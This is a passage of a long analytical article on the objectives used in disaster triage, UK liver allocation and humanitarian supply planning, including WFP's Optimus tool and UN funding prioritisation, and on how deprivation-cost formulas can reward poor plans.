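On a deprivation cost curve, each further hour without water adds more to the total than the one before, so a planner that minimises the total favours the people who have waited longest. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency and likely benefit, can't always favour them. An injured person's chance of survival can't fall below zero, so once it is close to zero, further delay does little extra harm. By then, an ambulance may save more lives by collecting somebody else.

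To save the most lives, a planner has to rank patients by how much their chance of survival would fall while they wait, rather than by how badly hurt they are. A patient with a 5% chance of survival can lose at most five percentage points by waiting, which may be far less than a patient with a 70% chance would lose.

### A fixed order

*Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents* (Mills, 2012) describes START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) as the most widely adopted triage protocol for mass-casualty incidents in the United States. Rescuers classify people who can walk away as minor (green). They check everyone else's breathing, circulation and ability to follow commands. People who will deteriorate fastest without care are classified as immediate (red), those who can safely wait for some time as delayed (yellow), and those expected to die even with care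 as expectant. Ambulances take all the immediate patients first, then the delayed, then the minor.

Rescuers can learn this order in advance and apply it without a computer, but it doesn't account for how many ambulances are available. If there are many immediate patients and few ambulances, delayed patients who had a good chance of survival may lose it while they wait.

There is also little evidence on how well such protocols work. *Mass Casualty Triage*, which proposed a national guideline for the United States, found little scientific evidence validating any of the available systems.

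### Maximising the expected number of survivors

The Sacco method replaces the fixed order with an optimisation program. Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, write the objective as

maximise the sum of P(s, t) × V(s, t) over all scores s and periods t.

V is the number of patients with score s whom ambulances collect in period t, and P is their chance of survival if collected then. The constraints are the number of patients with each score and the number of people the ambulances can carry in each period.

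The score runs from 0 to 12 and adds up points for breathing, pulse and response to commands or pain. Navin and colleagues estimated survival chances from hospital records, including those of 4,156 people with gunshot wounds. They had no such data on how untreated people deteriorate, so they asked 11 trauma care experts to estimate it. Combining the two sets of estimates for gunshot wounds gives the following chances.

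| Initial score | Chance if collected now | Chance after 30 minutes | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| 7 | 54% | 23% | 31 |
| 6 | 37% | 13% | 24 |
| 4 | 13% | 3.6% | 9 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 3 |

People with a score of 7 have the most to lose in the first half hour. Those with a score of 2 are in much worse condition but lose little by waiting. Those with a score of 8 can wait an hour before they start to decline.

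The researchers compared the method with START in simulations with 60 patients. The expected numbers of survivors with ten patients at each of the scores 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 were as follows. START has a range because it doesn't specify the order of patients within each class.

| People collected per half hour | Sacco method | START |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0 | 10.5 to 12.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.2 to 7.9 |
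| 6 | 11.2 | 0.8 to 4.3 |

Even if ambulances had collected everyone at once, the expected number of survivors would have been only 18.6. Navin and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their results to differences in the patients' injuries, but their figures for this upper limit show that transport became scarcer.

These gains probably exaggerate the method's advantage. All the simulated immediate patients had scores of 2 to 4, so none had more than a 13% chance of survival. Under START, they got the first 30 places, but a real paramedic might have classed some of them as expectant. All three researchers also worked for ThinkSharp, the company that sells the method.

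Other objections are practical. In one published example, the best order of scores was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, which rescuers would struggle to remember or explain. Mills cites a review of the response to a bridge collapse that concluded the method would not have helped, because casualties would have left before anyone could enter their data. Navin and colleagues offer simpler rules that medics can prepare beforehand, and these did almost as well in the simulations. But medics would still have to replace START's familiar classes with a new score.

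### When the delayed patients should go first

Mills kept START's classes and changed only the order of transport. He and his advisers, Argon and Ziya, published the resulting rule in *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* (2013). The dissertation calls it ReSTART and tests it in five scenarios, from very poor survival chances to fairly good ones. In the middle scenario, the chances of survival for somebody collected after t minutes are

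immediate: 0.24 / (1 + (t/47)^1.30)

delayed: 0.76 / (1 + (t/138)^2.17).

| Minutes before collection | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 76% |
| 30 | 15% | 73% |
| 60 | 10% | 65% |
| 90 | 7% | 54% |
| 120 | 5% | 44% |
| 180 | 4% | 27% |

At first the immediate patients lose more by waiting. After about 35 minutes, the delayed patients' chances start to fall faster.

Suppose there are four immediate and four delayed patients, and a single ambulance makes 30-minute round trips. The best order depends on how many people the ambulance can carry. The table shows the expected number of survivors among the eight.

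| People per trip | All immediate first | Two immediate, four delayed, two immediate | All delayed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **3.89** | 3.77 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 3.18 | **3.40** | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 2.44 | **2.85** |

Under START's order, the delayed patients wait only half an hour if the ambulance carries four people, and they lose little. If it carries one, the last of them waits three and a half hours, and putting the delayed patients first saves one more life on average.

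Mills gives a simple rule for finding the order. The planner takes the time when the delayed patients start to decline faster than the immediate ones, here 35 minutes, and subtracts half the time needed to collect all the delayed patients. The ambulance collects immediate patients until the resulting time, then collects all the delayed ones and returns for anyone left. In the example, the switch comes at 20 minutes with four people per trip and at 5 minutes with two. With one per trip, the result is negative, so the delayed patients go first. The rule works because it roughly centres the delayed patients' trips on the 35-minute mark, when the gap between the two groups' chances of survival is widest.

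In simulations with 50 patients and round trips averaging 30 minutes, the rule reduced critical mortality on average compared with START. Critical mortality is the percentage of immediate and delayed patients who die.

| Survival chances | 5 ambulances | 10 ambulances | 15 ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Poor | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Middle | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
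| Good | 6.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Best | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These gains are much smaller than those reported for the Sacco method, and they almost disappear when there are enough ambulances or when most patients will survive a wait. But always putting the delayed patients first would be a mistake. With the best survival chances and ten ambulances, critical mortality was 3.3% lower under Mills's rule than when delayed patients always went first.

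Mills built the survival curves from the Sacco method's estimates and one doctor's judgement of how Sacco scores match START's classes, so the results don't independently support the Sacco method. But the rule can work without very accurate curves. When Mills changed the numbers in the formulas at random by up to 10% without adjusting the rule, the rule did significantly worse than START in only 2 of 7,500 cases. The gains also shrank only slightly when rescuers wrongly classed 40% or 60% of delayed patients as immediate.

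The rule maximises a plain sum, so it can leave the worst off worse off. When the ambulance carries one person per trip, putting the delayed patients first lowers the smallest chance of survival in the group from 7% to 3%. Under maximin, the ambulance would therefore collect the immediate patients first, which would lower the expected number of survivors among eight people by one.

### Injury severity in relief routing

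Some relief-routing models combine medical priority with deprivation cost. *Emergency Relief Routing Models for Injured Victims Considering Equity and Priority* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) includes a relative deprivation cost in the objective to promote equity. It accounts for medical priority with a constraint that keeps the time an injured person suffers in transit within a tolerable limit.

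In tests of the models on the 2017 Houston flood, transporting people with different degrees of injury together cost less and caused less psychological suffering than transporting them separately, especially when supplies were limited.

A time limit is easier to set than a survival curve, but it contains less information. If the limit is two hours, arriving after 10 minutes counts the same as arriving after 119 minutes. Like other hard rules, a time limit also can't rank plans when there are too few vehicles to reach everyone in time, but an objective based on survival can.

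In *A multi-objective stochastic programming model to configure a sustainable humanitarian logistics*, Jamali, Ranjbar and colleagues (2022) consider patient severity in a model that aims to keep relief costs, deprivation costs and carbon emissions low. They applied it to the 2017 earthquake in Kermanshah, Iran, and found that cutting emissions did not necessarily raise relief costs but could conflict with reducing suffering. Because the model balances three goals, a small change in their weights could outweigh a patient's medical urgency.

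### A liver score that looked only five years ahead

The United Kingdom has used a benefit-maximising formula to allocate scarce donor livers since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient whenever a liver becomes available. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The scheme covers most adults on the list but only livers from donors who died of brain injury, which are about half of all donor livers.

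The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the health service considered three goals for allocating livers. Giving them to the sickest patients would minimise deaths on the waiting list, and giving them to those likely to live longest afterwards would get the most use from each liver. The service chose the third goal, benefit, which is the difference a transplant makes, as a balance between the other two.

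The score ignores everything after the fifth year, so it leaves out most of the decades of life that younger patients can gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive that long, so most groups of patients can expect about 4.5 of the five years with a transplant. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how long people would survive without one, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage because they usually survive longer.

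Suppose an older patient would live for 1.5 of the next five years without a liver transplant, and a younger patient for 3. With a transplant, each would live for 4.5. The older patient gains 3 years and the younger one 1.5, so the older patient gets the liver. Because only those five years count, this holds even if the transplant would add 12 years to the older patient's whole life and 30 to the younger one's.

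In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap underestimated younger patients' gain in life-years. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available.

#### What happened to waiting times and deaths

Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60. By 2023, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The "four times" in the headline refers to the growth in this gap, not to the wait itself. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, found that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal.

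Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, also report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients. But they add that death rates became equal across age groups and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The shift in livers did, however, make waiting times less equal across age groups.

The health service defended the scheme on the first of these grounds. Its chief nurse for transplants, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that it had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. The president of the British Transplantation Society added that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another.

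This defence is partly persuasive, but it describes a scheme based on need, whereas the stated goal was benefit. The record on deaths is also less clear over a longer period. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the change from regional to national sharing of livers may explain some of the improvement.

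The score also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so cancer patients rarely received a liver under it for its first three years. The developers had used separate data and formulas for the two groups, and researchers found the error only when they compared the predictions. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the score to argue for more transparency. The health service updated its estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

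#### The planned replacement

In 2025, a committee reviewed the scheme. Its draft report recommended a simpler score based on need that included quality of life and other clinical factors, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*. It also recommended an appeals process and said the score should not use age without adjustment. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in the patient's twenties or thirties, welcomed these proposals but complained that the service had failed for more than five years to make changes it had agreed to.

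The committee had finished its work by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the scheme would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote both critical studies, is one of the two people leading this stage.

A score based on need will not automatically help younger patients, because they are less likely to die soon. Extending the time limit would help them more directly, but it would require predictions over decades, and doctors already find it hard to predict survival after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues instead suggest a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to a distribution that society considers fair. A need-based score could also give hospitals more reason to exaggerate how ill their patients are.

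### Lives, life-years and disability

The liver dispute is partly about what a planner should count. Suppose two patients each need a ventilator to survive, but only one is available. One patient is a 30-year-old with a disability, who has a 60% chance of surviving with the ventilator and would then live for 30 years. The other is 60, has a 70% chance of surviving with it and would then live for 20 years. Some health economists multiply each year by a quality weight, which here is 0.7 for the younger patient and 1 for the older one.

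| What the planner maximises | Younger patient | Older patient | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.6 | 0.7 | Older |
| Expected life-years | 18 | 14 | Younger |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 12.6 | 14 | Older |

Supporters of counting life-years argue that someone who dies at 30 loses more than someone who dies at 60. The patient group made this argument in 2015, adding that younger people have not yet had the chance to live their lives. Opponents argue that every patient has only one life to lose, and that counting years also gives lower priority to people whose disabilities shorten their life expectancy.

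Quality weights are harder to defend when the planner is choosing between people. They can help a patient choose between two treatments, one of which would leave them in less pain. But in the ventilator example, the younger patient loses because of a disability that the ventilator isn't meant to cure. Narayanan and colleagues note that quality adjustment gives disabled people lower priority.

Hospitals faced this problem in 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators. Alabama's emergency plan had described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for a ventilator. The state withdrew the plan that April after the US health department's civil rights office intervened. In England, NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service, initially told hospitals to assess all adults with a frailty scale. Within days it added that doctors should not use the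 scale for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule barring organisations it funds from denying care based on measures that value extending disabled people's lives less than extending other people's.

Counting only the chance of surviving the present illness avoids valuing a disabled person's life less. It can still rank them last if their condition lowers that chance, which some people would also call unfair. Others want the formula to consider how people became ill. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients had often been born with their disease rather than bringing it on through drinking or drugs. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how much to penalise drinkers. They argue that planners often maximise a total because it is easy to calculate, although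 the public never agreed to that goal.

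## What do the planning systems now used by aid agencies optimise?

The World Food Programme (WFP) plans some of its largest food operations with Optimus, a program that minimises cost. It began developing the program in 2013 and has used it in Syria, Iraq, Yemen, Ethiopia and South Sudan. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) gives the full objective function, which adds up the costs of buying, moving, storing and handling food, plus overheads such as milling and monitoring. The function has no term for suffering or for how long people have gone without food. The developers knew of the alternative, since they refer readers to Holguín-Veras and colleagues' 2013 paper, which proposed deprivation costs, for goals other than cost.

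### How the food-basket program works

Optimus is a mixed-integer program with two main sets of decision variables. One is how many tonnes of each food WFP moves along each route in each month. The other is the ration, in grams of each food per person per day. A constraint links the two:

food delivered to a place = number of people × feeding days × daily ration.

The program therefore simultaneously chooses what people will eat and how to deliver it. This matters because a food that is cheap to buy can be expensive to deliver. For its operation in Nigeria, WFP paid an average of $0.24 per kilogram for wheat and $0.36 for sorghum, but after delivery both cost about the same. The table shows the daily cost to WFP of meeting one person's whole requirement for a nutrient from a single cereal.

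| Cereal | Delivered cost per kg | Energy | Protein | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | $1.13 | $0.66 | $0.84 | $1.46 |
| Sorghum | $0.86 | $0.54 | $0.41 | $0.42 |
| Wheat | $0.87 | $0.55 | $0.37 | $0.48 |
| White maize | $0.93 | $0.56 | $0.49 | $0.75 |

Sorghum is the cheapest source of energy and iron, and wheat is the cheapest source of protein. The program searches for the cheapest combination of these grains, oils, pulses and fortified foods that meets a nutrition target.

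WFP measures nutrition with the nutrient value score, which is the average share of the daily requirement that a ration supplies across 11 nutrients, with each share capped at 100%. A ration with ten nutrients in full and no vitamin C scores 91%, above the 90% for a ration with 90% of every nutrient, although people who ate nothing else would eventually get scurvy. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and were working with WFP's nutritionists on a better measure. Separate constraints on general rations limit any shortfall in energy, protein or fat to 10%.

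In test runs, the program also proposed rations that nobody would want to eat, such as half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil a day. These were the cheapest way to supply the nutrients, so this was the kind of specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues describe. The developers interviewed nutrition experts and turned their unwritten rules into constraints. For example, a general ration must now contain 250 to 500 grams of cereals and 15 to 40 grams of oil a day.

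### Trading cost against nutrition

WFP staff set targets, such as a nutrient value score of 95%, 30% of the food bought locally and everything delivered within three months, and the program finds the cheapest plan that meets them. By running it again with other targets, they can see what each level of nutrition costs. In one operation, a score of 100% cost $10.8 million a month and a score of 95% cost $8.8 million. The manager has to decide whether the extra nutrition is worth the money, and one who insists on 100% is implicitly valuing the last five points at $2 million a month or more.

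An earlier version let staff choose a different objective, such as nutrition or delivery time. Peters and colleagues dropped this option because the program took 3 to 20 times as long to find a solution when the objective included anything besides cost. They also defend cost as an objective, arguing that a lower cost per person lets WFP feed more people. This is a good argument when the agency is short of money and free to spend the savings on other people.

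#### Iraq

In October 2015, WFP's Iraq office asked for help redesigning its monthly family food parcel. The parcel cost $13.13 per person and supplied 1,844 kilocalories a day. The new version cost $11.54, or 12% less, and supplied 1,841 kilocalories with the same nutrient value score. All the savings came from changing the foods and their quantities, because the team found no significant savings in transport. With 800,000 people receiving the parcel, WFP saved about $1.3 million a month, enough to feed another 109,000 people.

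The new parcel scored the same for nutritional value as the old one, but that score was only 69%. Both supplied about 88% of the 2,100 kilocalories that WFP uses as a standard daily requirement. The program usefully cut the cost of an inadequate ration, but it did not determine whether WFP should use the savings to enlarge the ration, feed more people or cover a funding gap.

#### Yemen and Mali

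In Yemen, WFP was feeding three million people in late 2015 and wanted to reach six million. Peters and colleagues drew up a table showing how many people each ration could feed at each level of funding. The existing ration cost $55 million a month for four million people and $70 million for five million. A smaller ration, with 80% of the required kilocalories and a nutrient value score of 90%, would feed five million people for $55 million. WFP kept updating the table as the operation grew to reach 13 million people in 2019. The table helped managers plan this growth and explain the cost to donors, but they still had to choose between feeding more people and feeding each person better.

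In a test with data from Mali, allowing WFP to give some places cash instead of food reduced the cost per person by 13%. Under that plan, 53% of people would receive cash. Judging by what earlier recipients had bought, their nutrition score would be 73%, compared with 100% for those who received food. The average score would be about 86%, so part of the saving came from poorer nutrition, and the two figures have to be read together. Peters and colleagues note that cash also has benefits that are hard to put into a formula, such as dignity and the freedom to choose.

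### Equal rations as a constraint

Optimus gives everyone in the same category the same ration, wherever they live, and leaves nobody on its list unfed. Peters and colleagues write that it would be unethical to feed only conveniently located people. A remote village therefore gets the same rations even though it costs more to supply, whereas a plan that minimises total deprivation cost would give it less. Optimus does this without a Gini term or a welfare weight. When money is short, WFP typically prefers to give everybody a less nutritious ration rather than give full rations to fewer people.

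This equality applies only to people already on the list. The program takes the number of people in each place as given, partly because choosing both the number of people and the size of the ration would mean multiplying two variables, and the problem would no longer be linear. It also designs the ration for one category at a time, such as newly arrived refugees or nursing mothers, and leaves the others unchanged. It could design them all together, but WFP rarely does this because it is hard to put a number on the priority of one group over another, as a welfare weight does.

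### SCOUT and the other planning tools

SCOUT, a newer WFP tool, plans where to buy food, where to store it and how to ship it as far as the recipient countries. WFP has deployed it in West and Central Africa and in Eastern and Southern Africa. On SCOUT's project page, WFP reports that the tool saved $6.2 million in two years, including $2 million in 2024 from replanning stocks of one commodity in West Africa. In an article about its innovations, WFP gives the period as 18 months and says the money could feed 300,000 people for a month. WFP expects SCOUT to eventually save up to $25 million a year.

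The agency also measures success by speed and continuity. SCOUT has cut the time needed to plan supplies in an emergency from two weeks to one day. In 2023, according to the project page, quick replanning helped prevent a month-long interruption in nutrition programmes for 270,000 people. This last figure comes closer to measuring deprivation than the savings do, but it doesn't give extra weight to people who had already gone without the longest.

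The project page doesn't give SCOUT's objective function, and it mentions no deprivation cost. The factors WFP lists in its article are prices, transport costs, lead times and limits on access. The function could still include a penalty for running out of stock. But SCOUT's plans stop at the recipient country, so it would need other data to account for how long a particular village had been waiting.

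An outside evaluation of WFP's supply chain (WFP, 2025) describes two more tools with familiar objectives. PRISMA suggests how to move stocks within a country to cover as much demand as possible, which amounts to minimising unmet need. Route the Meals looks for cheaper delivery routes and warehouse locations, especially for school meals.

The evaluators measured the supply chain's efficiency with five indicators: the price of food per tonne, the cost of delivering food, the cost of delivering cash, losses after delivery, and the time food took to get from WFP's warehouse to the local partner that would hand it out. The last one leaves out the time people went without food before the shipment left and after it reached the partner, so even this indicator doesn't measure deprivation time.

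Managers do take waiting into account. Cost-efficiency was a consistent priority in the countries the evaluators visited, but speed came first in sudden crises such as the one in Gaza. The evaluators found little guidance on how to balance cost against time, quality and risk, so each country's senior managers decide case by case. Two offices could therefore accept very different costs to shorten the same wait. Holguín-Veras and colleagues wanted to prevent this inconsistency with a common curve.

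### Where agencies judge suffering

Agencies make most of their judgements about suffering before these programs run, when they assess needs and decide whom to help. One tool for assessing needs, WFP's HungerMap Live, is an online map that uses machine learning to estimate how many people are short of food where recent survey data are missing, but it does not allocate food. In its AI strategy, WFP cites the map as an example of an AI tool it has successfully scaled up.

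For UN appeals, aid organisations also sort people into five severity classes based on their needs and threats to their safety. Class 4 means extreme conditions and class 5 catastrophic ones. The classes became much more important in March 2025, when sudden funding cuts led the UN's emergency relief coordinator to ask every country team to narrow its plans. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, describes the two main criteria in *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025). Teams were to start with people and places in classes 4 and 5 and put life-saving activities first. They could then adjust the result to local circumstances. Plans for refugees and migrants instead used three tiers of activities, with food, water, shelter and emergency health care in the first.

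OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) again identified a smaller group to help first.

| Plan | People in need | People targeted | People prioritised | Cost for all targeted | Cost for those prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, after the cuts | 299 million | 179 million | 114 million | $44 billion | $29 billion |
| 2026, at launch | 239 million | 135 million | 87 million | $33 billion | $23 billion |

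This rule differs from maximising the number of people helped. In the 2026 plan, aid for the prioritised group cost about $264 per person. If the other $10 billion was entirely for the remaining 48 million people, their aid cost about $208 each. An agency with $23 billion that wanted to help as many people as possible would start with the cheaper group and could reach about 97 million, ten million more than are in the UN's priority group. OCHA justifies its choice with the principle of impartiality, which calls for reaching those in the most urgent distress first.

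Severity classes are less precise than deprivation cost curves. They don't show how much worse class 4 is than class 3, so planners can't use them to decide how many people in class 3 should outweigh one person in class 4. Two districts with almost the same needs can also be put in different classes. But the classes cover dangers that the curves leave out, such as violence, and aid workers can use them without assigning a monetary value to thirst.

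The official number of people in need also depends on how planners define need, so it can fall even if just as many people are suffering. Concern Worldwide, an aid organisation, criticises the UN system for adopting narrower definitions in the two years before the 2025 cuts.

#### When the money doesn't follow the priorities

Donors don't always provide enough even for a narrowed plan. By the end of June 2025, they had given $5.96 billion, according to OCHA's *Inter-Agency Coordinated Appeals* (2025). That was 13.5% of the full appeal and about a fifth of the narrowed one.

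Funding for 2026 was better, with donors covering about 71% of the appeal by early December, according to Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño* (2026). That is roughly $23 billion, about the expected cost of the prioritised part. Aid organisations reached 95 million people, according to the UN News report on allAfrica, but 31 million people with severe needs received nothing.

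Lack of money was one obstacle, but aid workers also can't reach some of these people, and donors often decide where their money goes. In a summary of the supply-chain evaluation for its board, WFP (2026) reports that only 11% of its funding in 2024 was flexible. If a donor has restricted money to one country, a planner can't move it to another where people are suffering more.

The UN is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 2027, or $250 per person. It is directing a larger share of its response to the most severe needs. The Palestinian plan requires $4.6 billion for about three million people, more than $1,500 each. A planner that maximised only the number of people helped would probably cut that plan first.

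The UN refugee agency has lowered its request to $7.1 billion for 2027, after raising only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it wanted for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). The number of displaced people remains close to a record high.

### Why have deprivation costs seen little use?

Aid agencies have been slow to adopt advanced routing programs of any kind, so their low use of deprivation costs does not necessarily mean that they have rejected the idea. *Evidence-Based Vehicle Planning for Humanitarian Field Operations* notes that researchers have proposed more and more such tools but that success stories are lacking, even though transport is the agencies' second-largest cost after salaries. Shefa, Milburn and Gralla (2026), in *Online path planning for disaster response*, found that responders had adopted few of the sophisticated models for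 finding a way through damaged roads.

One reason is that the models need information that field teams don't have. *Field Driven Heuristics for Routing Decisions in Humanitarian Supply Chains* points out that the models typically assume known probabilities, a stable road network and a continuous flow of information. After a disaster, roads may close without warning, rules can change abruptly and contact with field teams may break off. Shefa and colleagues conclude that responders need formal systems for sharing information and that researchers need to adapt to responders' goals and constraints.

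A deprivation cost objective also requires knowing when each place ran out of supplies and which curve to use. Peters and colleagues write that planning tools often fail after a trial because the data are too hard to keep collecting. They built Optimus around records that WFP already kept for budgets, payments and reports.

The published curves also don't fit WFP's main problem very well. Optimus plans by the month, and by default it counts a shipment that takes up to 20 days as arriving in the month it left, but on the high-priority curve the cost of a long wait doubles about every six hours. That curve also gives the cost of having none of a good, whereas many people who depend on WFP get some food but not enough. WFP therefore can't use it to decide whether to feed four million Yemenis or give five million a smaller ration.

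Managers also have to understand a plan before they will carry it out. Despite evidence that price uncertainty mattered, Peters and colleagues postponed a version of Optimus that would account for it, because decision-makers found such plans difficult to interpret. During the 2016 drought in southern Africa, a plan based on current prices could have cost up to $700,000 a month more than necessary if local and regional prices had risen. The evaluation summary reports that some country offices made their own spreadsheets because WFP's central tools didn't always meet their needs. A tool that relied on a disputed monetary value for suffering would probably be even harder to introduce.

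WFP can also shorten waits without calculating the harm they cause. It buys and stores some food before any country office orders it. Country offices that draw on these stocks wait 49 days on average, compared with about 143 days through other channels.

In *Humanitarian transportation planning*, Gralla and Goentzel (2018) attribute the limited use of optimisation partly to the difficulty of putting it into practice. They therefore based their proposed tool on the rules of thumb planners already use, and evaluated those rules to find possible improvements.

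A simple rule can sometimes do as well as a deprivation cost curve. In the five-point experiment, always sending the next truck to the place that has waited longest would match the best full-truckload plan when supplies are scarcest.

The same rule would do badly with the two villages on the valley road because it ignores how many people live in each. It would send the truck to the village of 100 before the village of 900 if the smaller village had waited just one hour longer. On the high-priority curve, the smaller village should go first only if its people have waited about nine hours longer, when a further hour would harm each of them about three times as much as each person in the larger village. Three times is enough, even though the larger village has nine times as many people, because going second delays the smaller village by three hours and the larger one by only one. An agency could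 use a curve to find such mistakes in advance and then give its staff a better rule, such as multiplying the waiting time by the number of people. Staff could apply that rule without a solver, and the agency could try several curves to see whether the rule still worked.

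## How can a plan score well on a suffering formula and still fail people?

A solver returns the plan with the lowest score, even if the score is low only because the modellers simplified something. Deprivation cost formulas contain several simplifications that can favour a bad plan. Some of the evidence comes from published experiments, and the rest from new, unpublished calculations that apply the 2016 curves to hypothetical villages.

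### When a small delivery resets the clock

In the models of Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, a delivery resets people's deprivation time to zero, so splitting a 48-hour gap into two of 24 hours cuts the cost on the high-priority curve from $1,418 to $151 per person. The delivery between the gaps can be very small. In the five-point experiment, the minimum was one hour's supply for everyone at the point. The researchers assumed three litres of drinking water a day in their New Orleans test, and at that rate an hour's supply would be 125 millilitres each, or about half a cup. The model treats someone who drinks that after a day without water as fully recovered, even though they are still very thirsty.

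A planner can lower the suffering score by splitting the same supplies into smaller deliveries. Suppose each person gets 60 hours' worth of the high-priority good over ten days, in evenly spaced deliveries.

| Supply per delivery | Deliveries | Length of each gap | Deprivation cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 | 25.7 h | $655 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 11.3 h | $205 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 3.0 h | $116 |

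Part of this improvement is real, because drinking a little every few hours is better than drinking normally for ten hours and then going without for a day. But people who receive a large delivery can ration it themselves. In the model, they use it at the full rate until it is gone, which exaggerates the advantage of small deliveries.

Transport costs and minimum shipment sizes limit what a planner can do. When supplies were scarcest and loads were flexible in the five-point experiment, the three nearest points got exactly the minimum in every delivery. The New Orleans test had a higher minimum of half a litre of water per person, enough for four hours. With a quarter of the needed supplies and 10 or 30 distribution points, the average shipment again equalled the minimum. The modellers' choice of minimum therefore largely determined how much water people got at a time.

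#### Less of a good, and a better score

The experiment with two goods on the same truck shows the problem most clearly. With full supplies, combining the goods replaced the farthest point's seven large deliveries of the low-priority good with 25 small ones, each exactly the permitted minimum. People there received 64.3% less of it and went without it for 215 of the 240 hours instead of 170. Their measured deprivation cost still fell by 22.4%, because each period without the good shrank from 21.3 hours to 8.3. Across all five points, the quantity of that good delivered fell from 49,000 units to about 24,100, while its deprivation cost fell by 1%.

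Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras present this as an efficient use of trucks that were already making the trip. They call the result apparently counterintuitive but don't describe it as a flaw, and for some goods it isn't one. An hour of electricity every nine hours may be more useful than ten hours in a row followed by almost a day without any.

For food, the same result would be alarming because the plan that provides less would get the better score. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, an hour's supply is about 88 kilocalories, roughly a small banana. Twenty-five such deliveries would provide about 2,200 kilocalories in ten days, compared with 6,100 from the seven large ones. Both amounts are far too low.

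#### Making the clock harder to reset

One remedy is to reset the clock only when a delivery meets everyone's needs for a full planning period. Van Steenbergen and colleagues use this rule with six-hour periods, so a district's deprivation time keeps rising after a partial delivery. Chang and colleagues also write off any stock too small to meet a full period's demand. Neither rule solves the problem completely, because one fully supplied period still resets the clock, however long people have waited.

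A better remedy would be for each delivery to reduce the deprivation time in proportion to its size. If each hour of supplies took three hours off, then at the farthest point a delivery of ten hours of supplies would erase the whole 21.3-hour gap before it. A delivery of one hour of supplies would take only three hours off an 8.3-hour gap, so the deprivation time would keep rising and reach 140 hours by the end of the plan. Any recovery rate between about 2.1 and 8.3 hours per hour of supplies would allow full recovery with the large deliveries but not with the small ones.

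Someone would then have to measure how fast people recover, which surveys about a single wait can't do. The planner would also have to track more history, making a model that was already hard to solve even harder.

An agency could instead require that everyone receive some minimum share of their needs in every three-day period. This rule is easier to check, but like other hard rules, it may be impossible to meet in a severe shortage.

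### When the model assumes that people have died

The full 2016 model forbids deliveries to places that have gone without a good for longer than people are assumed to survive. No published plan abandoned a village for this reason, because the researchers could not solve the full model and their simpler one has no survival limit. But an agency that used the rule could make serious mistakes if it set the limit too short or too long.

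Suppose the limit for water is 120 hours, as in the survey that Yang and colleagues describe. A village's last recorded supply ran out 118 hours ago, and the nearest truck is three hours away. The truck would arrive at 121 hours, so the constraint rules out the trip. If the villagers have been drinking from a spring that nobody reported, they are still alive, but the planner can never send them anything again. The formula still adds a penalty for their suffering at the end of the plan, but this doesn't affect the choice because every permitted plan includes the same penalty.

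If the limit is too long, the planner may send water to people who have died while others wait. On the high-priority curve, delaying water by an hour for one person who has waited 130 hours counts as much as the same delay for about 1,050 people who have waited 72 hours. A planner with a limit of 168 hours could therefore send water to one person who died at 120 hours before it sends any to 1,000 living people.

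The limit also does not protect people who receive very little. In the scarcest five-point plan with flexible loads, people at the nearest point had supplies for only 37 of the 240 hours. If the good were water, they would get less than half a litre a day for ten days. This could be life-threatening, but their clock would never pass 5.3 hours.

#### Capping the curve

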